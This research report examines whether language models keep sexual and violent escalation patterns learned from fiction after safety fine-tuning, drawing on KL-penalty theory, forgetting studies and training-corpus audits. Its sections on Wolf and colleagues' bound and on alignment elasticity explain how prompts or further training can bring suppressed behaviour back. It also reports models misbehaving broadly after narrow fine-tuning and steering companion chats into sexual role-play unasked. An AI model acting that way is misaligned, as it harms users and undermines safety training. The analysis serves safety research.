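# Escalation patterns that language models learn from fiction, and how far fine-tuning removes them

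## What an escalation script is and what it would mean to remove one

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do companion apps, where users hold continuing conversations with an AI character as friend, partner or fellow role-player. The models learn from enormous collections of text, including novels, fan fiction, erotica and logs of online role-play. Scenes in such writing often build towards sex or violence. The claim at issue is that models learn this build-up as a pattern, and that safety training hides the pattern without removing it.

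*The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which models learn heroes, villains and arcs of tension and resolution from human writing, and these patterns pull long conversations away from what the user wanted. This is a hypothesis, and none of the studies the paper reviewed had isolated the mechanism in long conversations. The same is true of the narrower claim about sex and violence.

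### How developers train a language model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, to reduce the error in these predictions. The model writes by adding a token to the text and then predicting the next one from the longer text, as Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026).

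Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge corpus, and it produces the base model. A base model continues a recipe as a recipe and a crime novel as a crime novel. To continue a story well, it has to represent what each character wants and knows, because a plausible continuation depends on both. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which a woman wants a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he is secretly after himself. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 had him supply a lukewarm reference.

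Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant or a character. Usually, people first write example answers to sample requests, and the model learns to produce them. Next, the model trains on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same request, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Two current pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, use example answers, then preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

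Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training meant to stop harmful output. It can use example answers or rewards. One form, refusal training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

Early post-training used far less computing than pretraining. For the largest versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training on example answers and 60 for the reward stage, together less than two per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. This ratio is weak evidence that most of what pretraining put in is still there, because computing effort does not measure how far behaviour moves. Marks and colleagues also note that post-training grew substantially during 2025.

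### From restaurants to fights

The term "script" comes from 1970s AI research. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson gave the idea its standard form in a 1977 book, which defines a script as "a stereotyped sequence of actions that defines a well-known situation" (in the wording of CogSci Summaries). Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975) had already worked through the example of a restaurant. A customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves, and each action creates the conditions for the next. The sequence can branch, since some customers order from a waiter and others pick up their food at a counter, but the branches rejoin at eating and paying. Schank noticed that a story can mention "the waitress" without introducing her, because the restaurant script already includes one. He thought that people learn scripts by repetition, and that someone with no experience of football games has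 no script for them. Bower (1979) lists a script's other standard parts as roles, props, conditions for starting and normal results.

Schank wrote out his restaurant script by hand. *Using Sentence-Level LSTM Language Models for Script Inference* (2016) recounts that such scripts were brittle and contained no probabilities. Later researchers turned to statistics on which events occur together in text, and any scripts inside a language model are statistical in this way. Escalation scripts are narrative scripts, which describe events as a story would. *ScEdit* (2025) distinguishes these from goal-oriented scripts, which list the steps towards some end.

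An escalation script is a learned sequence in which each step of a scene makes a more intense, sexual or violent next step more likely. For example, two neighbours in a story are discussing a hedge. One complains about its height and the other replies sarcastically. They start shouting, one jabs a finger at the other's chest, one shoves the other, and they fight. Whereas ordering makes eating possible in Schank's restaurant script, the sarcasm here only makes shouting more likely, and either neighbour could apologise or go indoors at any point. Most real quarrels like this end that way. But a novelist who spends a page on a quarrel usually means it to lead somewhere, and a model that learned this would predict novels better.

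A simple comparison helps to separate a script from an association between words. Let intensity run from 0 for calm talk to 5 for a fight, and take two scenes that both stand at level 3, shouting. One scene climbed there through levels 1 and 2. The other opened with shouting and has stayed there. A clear sign of an escalation script would be

P(level 4 next | climbed to 3) > P(level 4 next | stayed at 3).

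A model that had learned only that angry words keep company with angry words would treat the two scenes much alike.

### Four links, each of which can fail

The claim about fiction holds only if four things are true:

1. The sequences are in the training data.
2. The model learns them as sequences and not just as vocabulary.
3. They survive safety fine-tuning.
4. They cause what users see.

A model does not necessarily learn all the patterns in its training data. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a collection of training books that ranges from Nobel laureates to self-published erotica, and calls the influence of all this fiction on output strikingly weak, because models still struggle to write compelling long stories. There was once a similar gap with everyday scripts. In *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, Sancheti and Rudinger (2021) asked GPT-2, an early model,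 to list the events of baking a cake. One list put the cake on the table before it went into the oven, and others omitted or repeated steps.

More recent models carry some information about where a story is going. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each and labelled every main event as a change within a character, between characters or in the story world. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states, the numbers inside the network at a given point in the text, to predict the types of events not yet written. The classifiers beat the base rates for at least four events ahead, but their advantage over predictors given only the text so far was limited to the next event. This is evidence that models represent sequences of events over a short range. It doesn't show whether they represent escalation, because a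 shove and a reconciliation can both count as changes between characters.

Rigby and colleagues think their own hypothesis faces a serious objection, because what a model learns from its corpus may not survive fine-tuning. By the time people use a model, its developer has retrained it repeatedly on human judgments of good answers. If that retraining changes behaviour thoroughly enough, nobody can simply trace a deployed model's habits back to the corpus.

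A pattern could also survive fine-tuning but have little effect on what users see. A violent turn in a chat may come from the user's own hints or from the instructions an app's developer wrote for the character. It may also come from the rewards used in training. Marks and colleagues describe how training for user engagement could produce a mechanism that tries out different personas (the characters a model writes as) until one holds the user's attention. Models may also not raise the stakes much by default. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports that top models wrote stories with the lowest narrative tension of any corpus it evaluated, though its measure depends on how hard an ending is to predict, so a low-tension story could still be violent.

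### Three kinds of behaviour

Discussions of the subject often run together three things that a model might do.

A model that writes violent or sexual fiction on request has not necessarily failed its safety training. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a developer's rule against erotica and extreme gore that makes an exception for creative and other contexts where such content is appropriate. One of the rule's illustrations is a request for a steamy story. The acceptable and unacceptable replies open with the same sentence of rising tension and differ only where the unacceptable one becomes explicit. A model needs the build-up to write either reply, so removing the escalation script altogether would remove its ability to write the permitted scene along with the forbidden one.

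The claim about fiction would best explain a different behaviour, in which a model steers a neutral scene towards sex or violence without being asked. For example, a user asks for a scene about two neighbours and a hedge, and the model writes a brawl. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of users of the companion app Character.AI, found a small community on Reddit who were surprised or annoyed at how readily chatbots turned conversations into sexual role-play. Complaints about too little sexual behaviour were far more common. Both groups describe a mismatch with what they wanted, but users' reports cannot show which part of the training caused it.

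The assistant itself might also behave like a character in a story, even when no one has asked for fiction. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned in pretraining. They consider the possibility that the model also simulates a story around this character, one that "might go in unwelcome directions", as when a helpful figure slowly becomes corrupt. They are unsure how complete their account is. In one of their examples, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, a stock motif in stories about AI takeover. They find it very unlikely that post-training encouraged that goal, so the motif probably came from pretraining text. But the researchers had supplied the secret themselves, and a borrowed motif is not an escalating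 sequence. A model could borrow the motif and still write the neighbours' conversation about their hedge without escalating it.

### Suppression and erasure

Suppressed material is still in the model but rarely shown, while erased material would have to be learned afresh. Either could explain why a model never writes a fight under ordinary prompts, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. They can try unusual prompts or look for the material in the hidden states. The most telling test is to train the model briefly on the missing material. If it learns the material much faster than a comparable model that never had it, some of the material was still there.

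In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed suppression and erasure happening separately. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol had, in the main experiment, six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The share of deleted expansions in the models' output soon fell from about half to near zero. But swapping a kept expansion for a deleted one still barely altered the hidden state, and the models could still use passages full of deleted expansions to predict what followed. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

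The two processes also had different causes and depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. A steady push from the training data drove the suppression, which took time proportional to 1/η. Random jitter in the adjustments made the internal representations decay, which took time proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third would make suppression take three times as long and decay nine times as long. A penalty that held the weights near their pretrained values could preserve the representations without slowing the change in output.

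Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. French disappeared from the output well before 100 steps, but the internal signs of forgetting appeared only after about 100. Before that point, the model recovered its French at once when French text returned to training, but afterwards it relearned much less readily. This partly supports the claim about fiction and partly weakens it, because output can change while the underlying pattern stays intact, but long enough fine-tuning can erode the pattern too. The experiments used example text and no reinforcement learning, and in larger models trained to write code, the output changed separately from the internal pattern only in limited cases. It is unknown whether a way of building a scene behaves like a grammar rule or a language.

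Other work suggests why the output might change first. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that suppression depends on the decoder, the part of the network that turns hidden states into words, while erasure depends on the rest of the network. The decoder can learn to ignore what the rest still encodes. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) partly exposed a suppressed signal in a very small network by restoring a single saved parameter. The paper notes that this does not establish the same dynamics in language models.

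Researchers disagree about when material has been erased from a model rather than suppressed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts material as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if the model can relearn some of it with light fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) is stricter. It counts material as truly forgotten only if even someone with full access to the model's weights cannot recover it, and it adds a middle grade between suppression and forgetting for material that is weakened but not gone. Material that the first paper counts as erased may therefore be only suppressed by the second paper's standard. The stricter standard is more useful for escalation scripts, because companies fine-tune models for role-play and could accidentally restore a pattern that comes back with a little training.

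### What a direct test would need

No published study has followed an escalation script through all four links. Rigby and colleagues sketch a minimum study of their broader hypothesis. It would need a set of conversations that includes sessions of at least 20 turns, a record of what each user wanted at the start and at the end, and a classifier that scores every turn for narrative roles. Scores that did not rise with conversation length would count against the hypothesis. A rise would show drift, but not that stories had caused it. To test the cause, they suggest fine-tuning models on either texts with classic narrative arcs or structurally neutral texts of equal length, then comparing how the models behave on unrelated tasks. A full test of the narrower claim would need two models, one pretrained with escalating fiction and one without it. Both would get the same safety fine-tuning and then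 be given a neutral scene.

Without such a test, this report has to rely on other kinds of evidence. Theory can suggest whether to expect pretrained patterns to survive fine-tuning. Inventories of training text, and cases such as the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, provide evidence about what models had to learn from. Controlled experiments change the stories in the training data and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Studies of refusal and of unlearning, which is training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge or behaviour, test how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. Measurements of model output show whether scenes escalate in practice, and reports from companion apps record what users say they encountered.

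## Theoretical reasons why fine-tuning might leave the patterns in place

Developers who train a language model on rewards usually also penalise it for moving too far from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without this penalty, the best possible model would write only the single highest-scoring text. In practice, training on reward alone makes prose repetitive and less fluent. The penalty prevents this, but it also keeps the finished model close to its starting point, which is the best-understood reason to expect pretrained patterns to survive.

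### What the best model looks like under a KL penalty

The penalty is based on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let x be the text so far and y a possible continuation. The fine-tuned model gives y the probability π(y | x), and the model it started from, the reference model, gives it π_ref(y | x). The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, weighted by how often the fine-tuned model writes each continuation:

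KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It is zero when the models agree exactly, and it grows as the fine-tuned model shifts towards text that was improbable under the reference model. Training looks for the model with the highest value of

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward for continuing x with y, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. The best model, π*, has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

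π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all continuations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which uses the formula to rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

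A finite penalty can make a continuation rare but cannot rule it out, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. A strict yes-or-no rule sets the target probability of any text that breaks it to exactly zero. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse.

Under the formula, two continuations with the same reward also keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If every brawl loses six points, a brawl that builds up through shouting and shoving becomes less likely by the same factor as one that comes out of nowhere. Brawls become rare, but those that remain build up this way as often as they did before training.

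However, the reference model is usually not the base model. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, it is a model already trained on example answers. The formula therefore protects whatever remains after that training of the pretraining prior, which is what the model would tend to write based on pretraining alone. The formula applies to both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization because they have the same objective.

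### The neighbours again, with numbers

Suppose β is 1 and the reward is −6 for any continuation in which the two neighbours' quarrel over the hedge escalates, and 0 for any other. This penalty divides the odds of escalation by e⁶, or about 403. In an opening turn, where escalation has a probability of 0.02, the odds fall from 1:49 to about 1:19,800. In a scene where the neighbours are already shouting and escalation has a probability of 0.9, they fall from 9:1 to about 1:45.

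| Scene | Probability of escalation before | After a penalty of 6 | After a penalty of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening turn | 0.02 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 8 million |
| Already heated | 0.9 | about 1 in 46 | about 1 in 18,000 |
| Already heated, never covered by the reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The same penalty leaves escalation more than 400 times as likely in the heated scene as in the opening turn. A developer who tested only opening turns would almost never see the model escalate. The model also moves much further from its reference in the heated scene, where the KL divergence is about 2.1, compared with 0.02 in the opening turn. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the penalty, because only their ratio enters the formula.

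The last row is a worst case. If the reward treats all continuations of a scene alike, their probabilities stay the same under the formula. If training never includes the scene, the formula doesn't apply, and the outcome depends on how the network generalises from other scenes. For example, a penalty on brawls between neighbours would probably also make brawls between colleagues less likely.

Real training only approximates π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. A simpler method, best-of-N, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence and finds that best-of-N comes close to it on safety and summarisation data. Best-of-N has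 the same difficulty with strong priors. If 2 per cent of answers escalate, the chance that two answers both do is 1 in 2,500. If 90 per cent escalate, it takes about 36 answers to reduce the chance that all of them do to 1 in 46. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), the learning signal concentrates on the first few tokens, so training may also fall short of the optimum later in a reply.

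### How a conversation can bring rare behaviour back

The formula takes the scene so far as given. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied what happens as the text gets longer. Their framework, behaviour expectation bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and rates a model by the average score of the sentences it writes. It treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

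P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here α is the share of the bad part before any conversation begins. Safety training can make α tiny, but each new sentence shifts the shares towards whichever part was more likely to have produced it. Suppose a sentence typical of P₋ adds, on average, at least d to the log-odds of P₋. If α is 0.001 and d is 2, the bad part's share reaches about 5 per cent after two such sentences, 29 per cent after three and 75 per cent after four.

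Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a prompt that brings the average score below γ + ε. In this expression γ is a negative score that the bad part never exceeds in any context, and ε is a margin as small as one likes. The number of sentences that suffices is

(1/d) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The length of the prompt needed to bring out the bad behavior depends on the logarithm of α, so safety training that reduces α lengthens the prompt only slightly. When d is 2, making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only three or four sentences.

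Escalation scripts could work this way, with stories that escalate as one part and stories that do not as the other. A scene that has escalated from calm talk to shouting is more typical of stories that escalate than a scene that opened with shouting, so the escalation itself makes a fight more likely to come next.

To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat, a model already trained on human feedback. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express the negative side of agreeableness and used it in place of P₋. As the chat model was given longer passages from the copy, its predictions converged on the copy's. Its behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to what the fitted values implied, and a standard prompt for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they tried, they estimated that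 log 1/α was between 18 and 30, which puts the bad part's initial share between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They also estimated that d was five times larger in the chat model than in its pretrained counterpart. Human feedback may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring back, though they leave this as a conjecture.

The framework's assumptions fit fiction poorly. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the proof requires a bad part that stays bad in every context and stays distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. Violent novels don't fit these requirements well because they have long calm chapters. The theorem is also about prompts chosen to cause the change, and it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would write one by accident.

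In a version of the theorem for conversations, the model's own calm replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user has to supply more text to overcome them. In role-play, the model's replies could have either effect, because it writes about half of the scene. If its lines become more heated, they add to the evidence for a story that escalates.

### Elasticity under further training

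Wolf and colleagues analyze a model whose weights never change, but the companies behind companion apps often train a model further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to undo safety training first, a tendency they call elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. Text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store, so the compression rate measures how well the model fits a dataset. They consider a large dataset that represents pretraining, a small one that represents safety training, and a still smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, the model fits both of the others less well, but its fit to the safety data worsens faster, by a factor on the order of the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the safety data, the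 model would lose its fit to the safety data roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same pull.

The proof assumes that the texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and the rest form a long tail. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation. The proof also assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together. This seems the more serious gap, because real training uses the datasets one after another, and a network often retains its most recent training best. Luo and colleagues' bilingual model, for example, soon stopped writing French.

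In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained later versions on text from earlier ones, and earlier versions on text from later ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' text gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and for the two Llama 2 models on safety data none was larger than about 0.014. Since the two directions used different texts, some of the difference may reflect which texts were easier to predict.

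The second experiment is closer to role-play training. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored better at first, but they declined faster once training on the negative examples began, and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (the sizes compared ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

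This is consistent with elasticity, but the negative examples taught the unwanted behaviour directly, so a model learning it from scratch might also change quickly and then level off. A better test for escalation scripts would train the model further on harmless stories and check whether its scenes became more violent anyway.

### Post-training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant in Bayesian terms. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each post-training example is evidence for the versions that would have given the example answer and against the others. The result is still a distribution, and the text of a conversation can shift it again. Villains, seducers and brawlers from fiction would remain in the model as characters that the Assistant is unlikely to resemble by default.

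Some odd effects of fine-tuning fit this account. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying for example that there were 38 American states. A writer who uses those names probably lived at that time, so the training made the model more likely to take on the character of such a writer as well as the vocabulary. Other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow tasks, and it began to misbehave in many other contexts. Marks and colleagues report that the internal feature that most strongly controlled this misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

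Comparisons of models before and after post-training also suggest that fine-tuning leaves most existing features in place. In one study, fewer than 1 per cent of the internal features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding old features than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

For sexual content, they suggest that a model trained never to produce it might still simulate the same scenes and characters as before, with something like a content filter between the simulation and the output. The filter would block the pattern's expression but leave the pattern intact. They offer this as an analogy and do not report finding such a filter.

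Companion apps may rely on the pretraining prior even more heavily, because they often specify a character in a few hundred words. The blog post *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* describes a test in which a 300-word description mentioned that a character was half French, and the model, playing her, immediately began talking about wine and cheese. The post speculates that Character.AI's bots play famous characters well because their models learned about them from fan fiction. If so, the models might also have learned there how scenes with those characters usually develop, though the post does not test this.

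Other findings suggest that post-training does more than select a character. Marks and colleagues find that post-trained models are extremely resistant to writing some kinds of very harmful content, even in plain text where no Assistant is speaking. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss that would assign it either a harmless task or a harmful one. It gave a probability of 88 per cent to the result that led to the harmless task and 1 per cent to the other. In many variants of the test, the pretrained model typically stayed near 50 per cent for each. The Assistant's preferences had evidently spread into text written in someone else's voice, and they could also spread into a story. Marks and colleagues therefore think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates a distribution over characters.

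### The narrative hypothesis and its tests

The accounts so far would apply to almost any pattern in the training data. Rigby and colleagues give the fullest statement of the view that narrative patterns in particular survive fine-tuning and appear in the model's output. They also predict that story conventions influence the model more as a conversation gets longer, and that this influence becomes harder to correct.

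Their paper is a literature review and reports no new experiment. They searched for studies using the keywords "AI" and "Human Writing" and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work. Their closest evidence on conversation length is a study of several models in which putting many examples in a prompt weakened safety training, and adding more weakened it further. The study shows that long contexts can overcome training, but its examples demonstrated the unwanted behaviour directly and did not involve stories.

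Some of the evidence that Rigby and colleagues cite could also support the opposite conclusion. One study found that models play characters less faithfully the more villainous they are, replacing subtle malice with crude aggression. The study mostly attributed this to safety training. Rigby and colleagues suggest instead that kind characters dominate human writing and that the models reflect this. But if pretraining favours kind characters, it is harder to argue that it also pulls conversations towards antagonists.

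The paper is more useful for its predictions. Rigby and colleagues would regard their hypothesis as false if scores for narrative roles failed to rise with conversation length, or if either of these results appeared:

- Directions in the model's hidden states that correspond to traits such as challenge, subversion or narrative tension show no systematic growth over a conversation.
- People in long conversations are no more likely than people in short ones to have their original goal reframed or displaced.

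As it stands, the test of hidden states could reject the hypothesis when it is true, because stories usually resolve their tension, and a model that followed a complete narrative arc would show tension rising and then falling. The test of users' goals could accept the hypothesis when it is false, because long conversations wander for many reasons unrelated to fiction. None of the three tests measures sex or violence, so none could detect an escalation script directly.

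### Rare, frequent and negligible

A non-zero probability is weak evidence that a model has kept an escalation pattern. Language models convert their internal scores into probabilities with a function that never gives exactly zero, so even a network with random weights assigns a tiny probability to a story in which an argument over a hedge becomes a brawl. The theory supports the claim that a pattern survives fine-tuning only where it predicts that escalation stays reasonably likely in some contexts, or that the steps of an escalation keep their odds relative to one another.

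*The Invisible Leash* (2025), a study of how reward training affects correct answers, draws a related distinction between answers that are possible in principle and answers that turn up in a realistic number of samples. Many answers are too improbable for anyone ever to see. In the neighbours example, if the probability of escalation were 1 in 20,000, a tester who sampled the opening turn 1,000 times would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing none. An app with millions of conversations would still produce some. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, which could remove even those.

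Well-chosen training can also make the probabilities much smaller. In the worked example, escalation is about as rare in the heated scene with a penalty of 12 as it is in the opening turn with a penalty of 6. Wolf and colleagues' bound implies that it takes a longer prompt to make a better-trained model misbehave, so limiting prompt length could in theory protect it. Developers could also include heated scenes in their reward training without contradicting the formula.

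How much this matters depends on the length of the scene. Suppose a heated role-play lasts 30 replies, each with the same independent chance of escalation. The chance that the scene escalates at some point is nearly one half if the chance per reply is 1 in 46, and about 1 in 600 if it is 1 in 18,000.

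## What the training text contains, and the case of AI Dungeon

A model can learn an escalation script only if its training text contains escalating scenes. Researchers can look for such scenes in a few public collections of novels, fan fiction and role-play logs, but many developers of commercial models publish too little about their training text for anyone else to check it. The text-adventure game AI Dungeon is a partial exception because players recovered the stories its developer had used for fine-tuning.

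### Self-published novels

BookCorpus has helped train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT built it from free books of at least 20,000 words on Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. They reported 11,038 books and about 985 million words. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) found only 7,185 different books in the files, because many novels appeared more than once.

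Romance made up 26.1 per cent of the collection and fantasy 13.6 per cent. Romance accounted for 16.0 per cent of all the books that Smashwords listed publicly in 2021. Bandy and Vincent connect the genre's prominence to the self-publishing market, where authors find explicit romance especially profitable.

They also searched for words on a widely used list of obscene terms and found them in 984,028 of the 74 million sentences, or about 1.3 per cent. A random sample ranged from mild swearing to slurs and pornographic dialogue. The count is an imprecise measure of the content because it includes a character who swears after dropping a plate and leaves out a violent scene told in ordinary words.

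BookCorpus probably has less erotica than Smashwords as a whole. Smashwords hides erotica from its listings unless a visitor changes a setting, and the published descriptions of the corpus don't mention changing it. Some explicit books still got in under other genres. One romance novel in the set opens with a notice that it may contain explicit sex, drug use and violence. Bandy and Vincent warn that a model trained on many such books could produce pornographic text in very different contexts, though they did not test any models. BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 successor, has 17,868 books, 18.0 per cent of them romance. It is part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

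### Fan fiction

Fan fiction is available in much larger amounts. Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit site where fans post stories about existing characters, held 17.81 million works in June 2026. Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, collected nearly all of its public works up to August 2021. The collection has 7.9 million works and 58 billion words, almost 60 times the length of BookCorpus. They wanted to teach programs to assign content warnings, and they did not release the text of the stories.

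In 2025, a user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, released the text of stories from Archive of Our Own. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, by nyuuzyou, describes a collection of about 12.6 million works with their ratings and warnings. Access ended after a copyright complaint. The card records 2,244 downloads in one month, but this does not establish that anyone trained a model on the stories. Another dataset, yrtsk's *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, lists about 13 million works without their text and includes training generative models among its purposes.

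Ordinary web scraping may have brought fan fiction into training data earlier. Many developers train on pages collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the web. *FicSim* (2025), which introduces a fan fiction dataset for testing language models, reports that AO3 blocked Common Crawl in December 2022. The dataset includes only stories begun after the block. Older stories could be in the training data of many models, but it is unknown how many Common Crawl collected.

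### How much of it is sexual or violent

Authors on AO3 give each work an audience rating and can add warnings about its content. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) counted the site's standard warning for graphic violence across almost the whole archive. Wiegmann and colleagues sorted millions of the site's informal tags into 36 kinds of warning, then selected 1.09 million English works that had at least one of these warnings. *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016) describes excerpts supplied by Wattpad, another story-sharing site, which has a separate section for readers aged 17 and over.

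| Works counted | Label | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of AO3, at an early date | Rated Explicit | about 18% | AO3 |
| All of AO3, at an early date | Rated Mature | 16% | AO3 |
| 7.87 million AO3 works | Graphic violence | 7.3% | Wolska and colleagues |
| 1.09 million AO3 works with a warning | Sexual acts | 56% | Wiegmann and colleagues |
| 1.09 million AO3 works with a warning | Violence | 14% | Wiegmann and colleagues |
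| 2.18 million Wattpad excerpts | From the 17+ section | 2.2% | *Sex, drugs, and violence* |

The 56 per cent figure is far too high for AO3 as a whole, because Wiegmann and colleagues left out works without warnings. The 7.3 per cent figure is probably too low, because AO3 lets authors decline to give specific warnings, and in the site's early figures they did so for about a quarter of works. The Wattpad share may not match the whole site, because the company chose what to supply.

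Most works on AO3 are mild by their authors' own ratings. In the early figures, about 61 per cent were rated suitable for general audiences or teenagers. But the archive is so large that even a minority of its works is a lot of text. Wiegmann and colleagues labelled about 617,000 works as containing sexual acts, more than 80 times the number of different books in BookCorpus.

### Whether the scenes escalate

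These totals show that sexual and violent fiction is plentiful, but not that its scenes escalate. An escalation script depends on what happens next in a scene that has already become heated. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 stories contain graphic violence, that 100 of the 1,000 include a quarrel that builds to shouting, and that 60 of those quarrels end in a fight. A model trained on these stories would learn that such quarrels usually turn violent. If 600 of the stories included such a quarrel and still only 60 of the quarrels ended in a fight, the model would learn that they usually don't. An archive's count of violence warnings would be 70 in both cases.

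The labels also apply to whole works. Wolska and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from them how much of a story is violent or where the violence occurs.

Their experiments compared two kinds of program trained to recognise stories with a violence warning. One used the words and word pairs that occurred in a story and ignored almost all of their order. The other, based on BERT, processed the words in sequence but was given only the first 512 tokens, a fraction of most stories. The word-based program did at least as well in nearly every comparison. On the easiest set, it scored 0.798 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 0.737 for BERT. Vocabulary alone therefore identifies many violent stories, and a model could learn this simpler kind of pattern in place of a script. The comparison is only weak evidence about the value of word order, however,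 because BERT was given so little of most stories.

Length also matters, because a very short story that is explicit from its first line would teach a model the vocabulary of a sexual scene but no build-up. The median work in Wiegmann and colleagues' subset is about 3,000 words long and has a single chapter, and sexual content is more common in the shortest works. Other stories do build up, and fans on AO3 use the informal tag "slow burn" for a romance that takes a long time to develop.

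Scores for separate passages would be a better test. Three annotators marked the parts of over 1,000 excerpts in the Wattpad data that contained sex, substance abuse or violence, and graded them on a four-point scale. Researchers could use such grades to check whether intensity tends to rise through a scene, and whether a scene that climbed to a given level then goes higher than one that started at that level. The excerpts average 931 words on the main site and 1,597 in the 17+ section, which is long enough for a scene but not for the plot of a novel.

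### Role-play logs

*PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) contains 25,940 conversations with characters on the companion app Character.AI, about 1.05 million messages in all. Volunteers began copying their own chats with a browser script in December 2022. The logs were meant for role-play fine-tuning, which trains a model further to make it better at staying in character.

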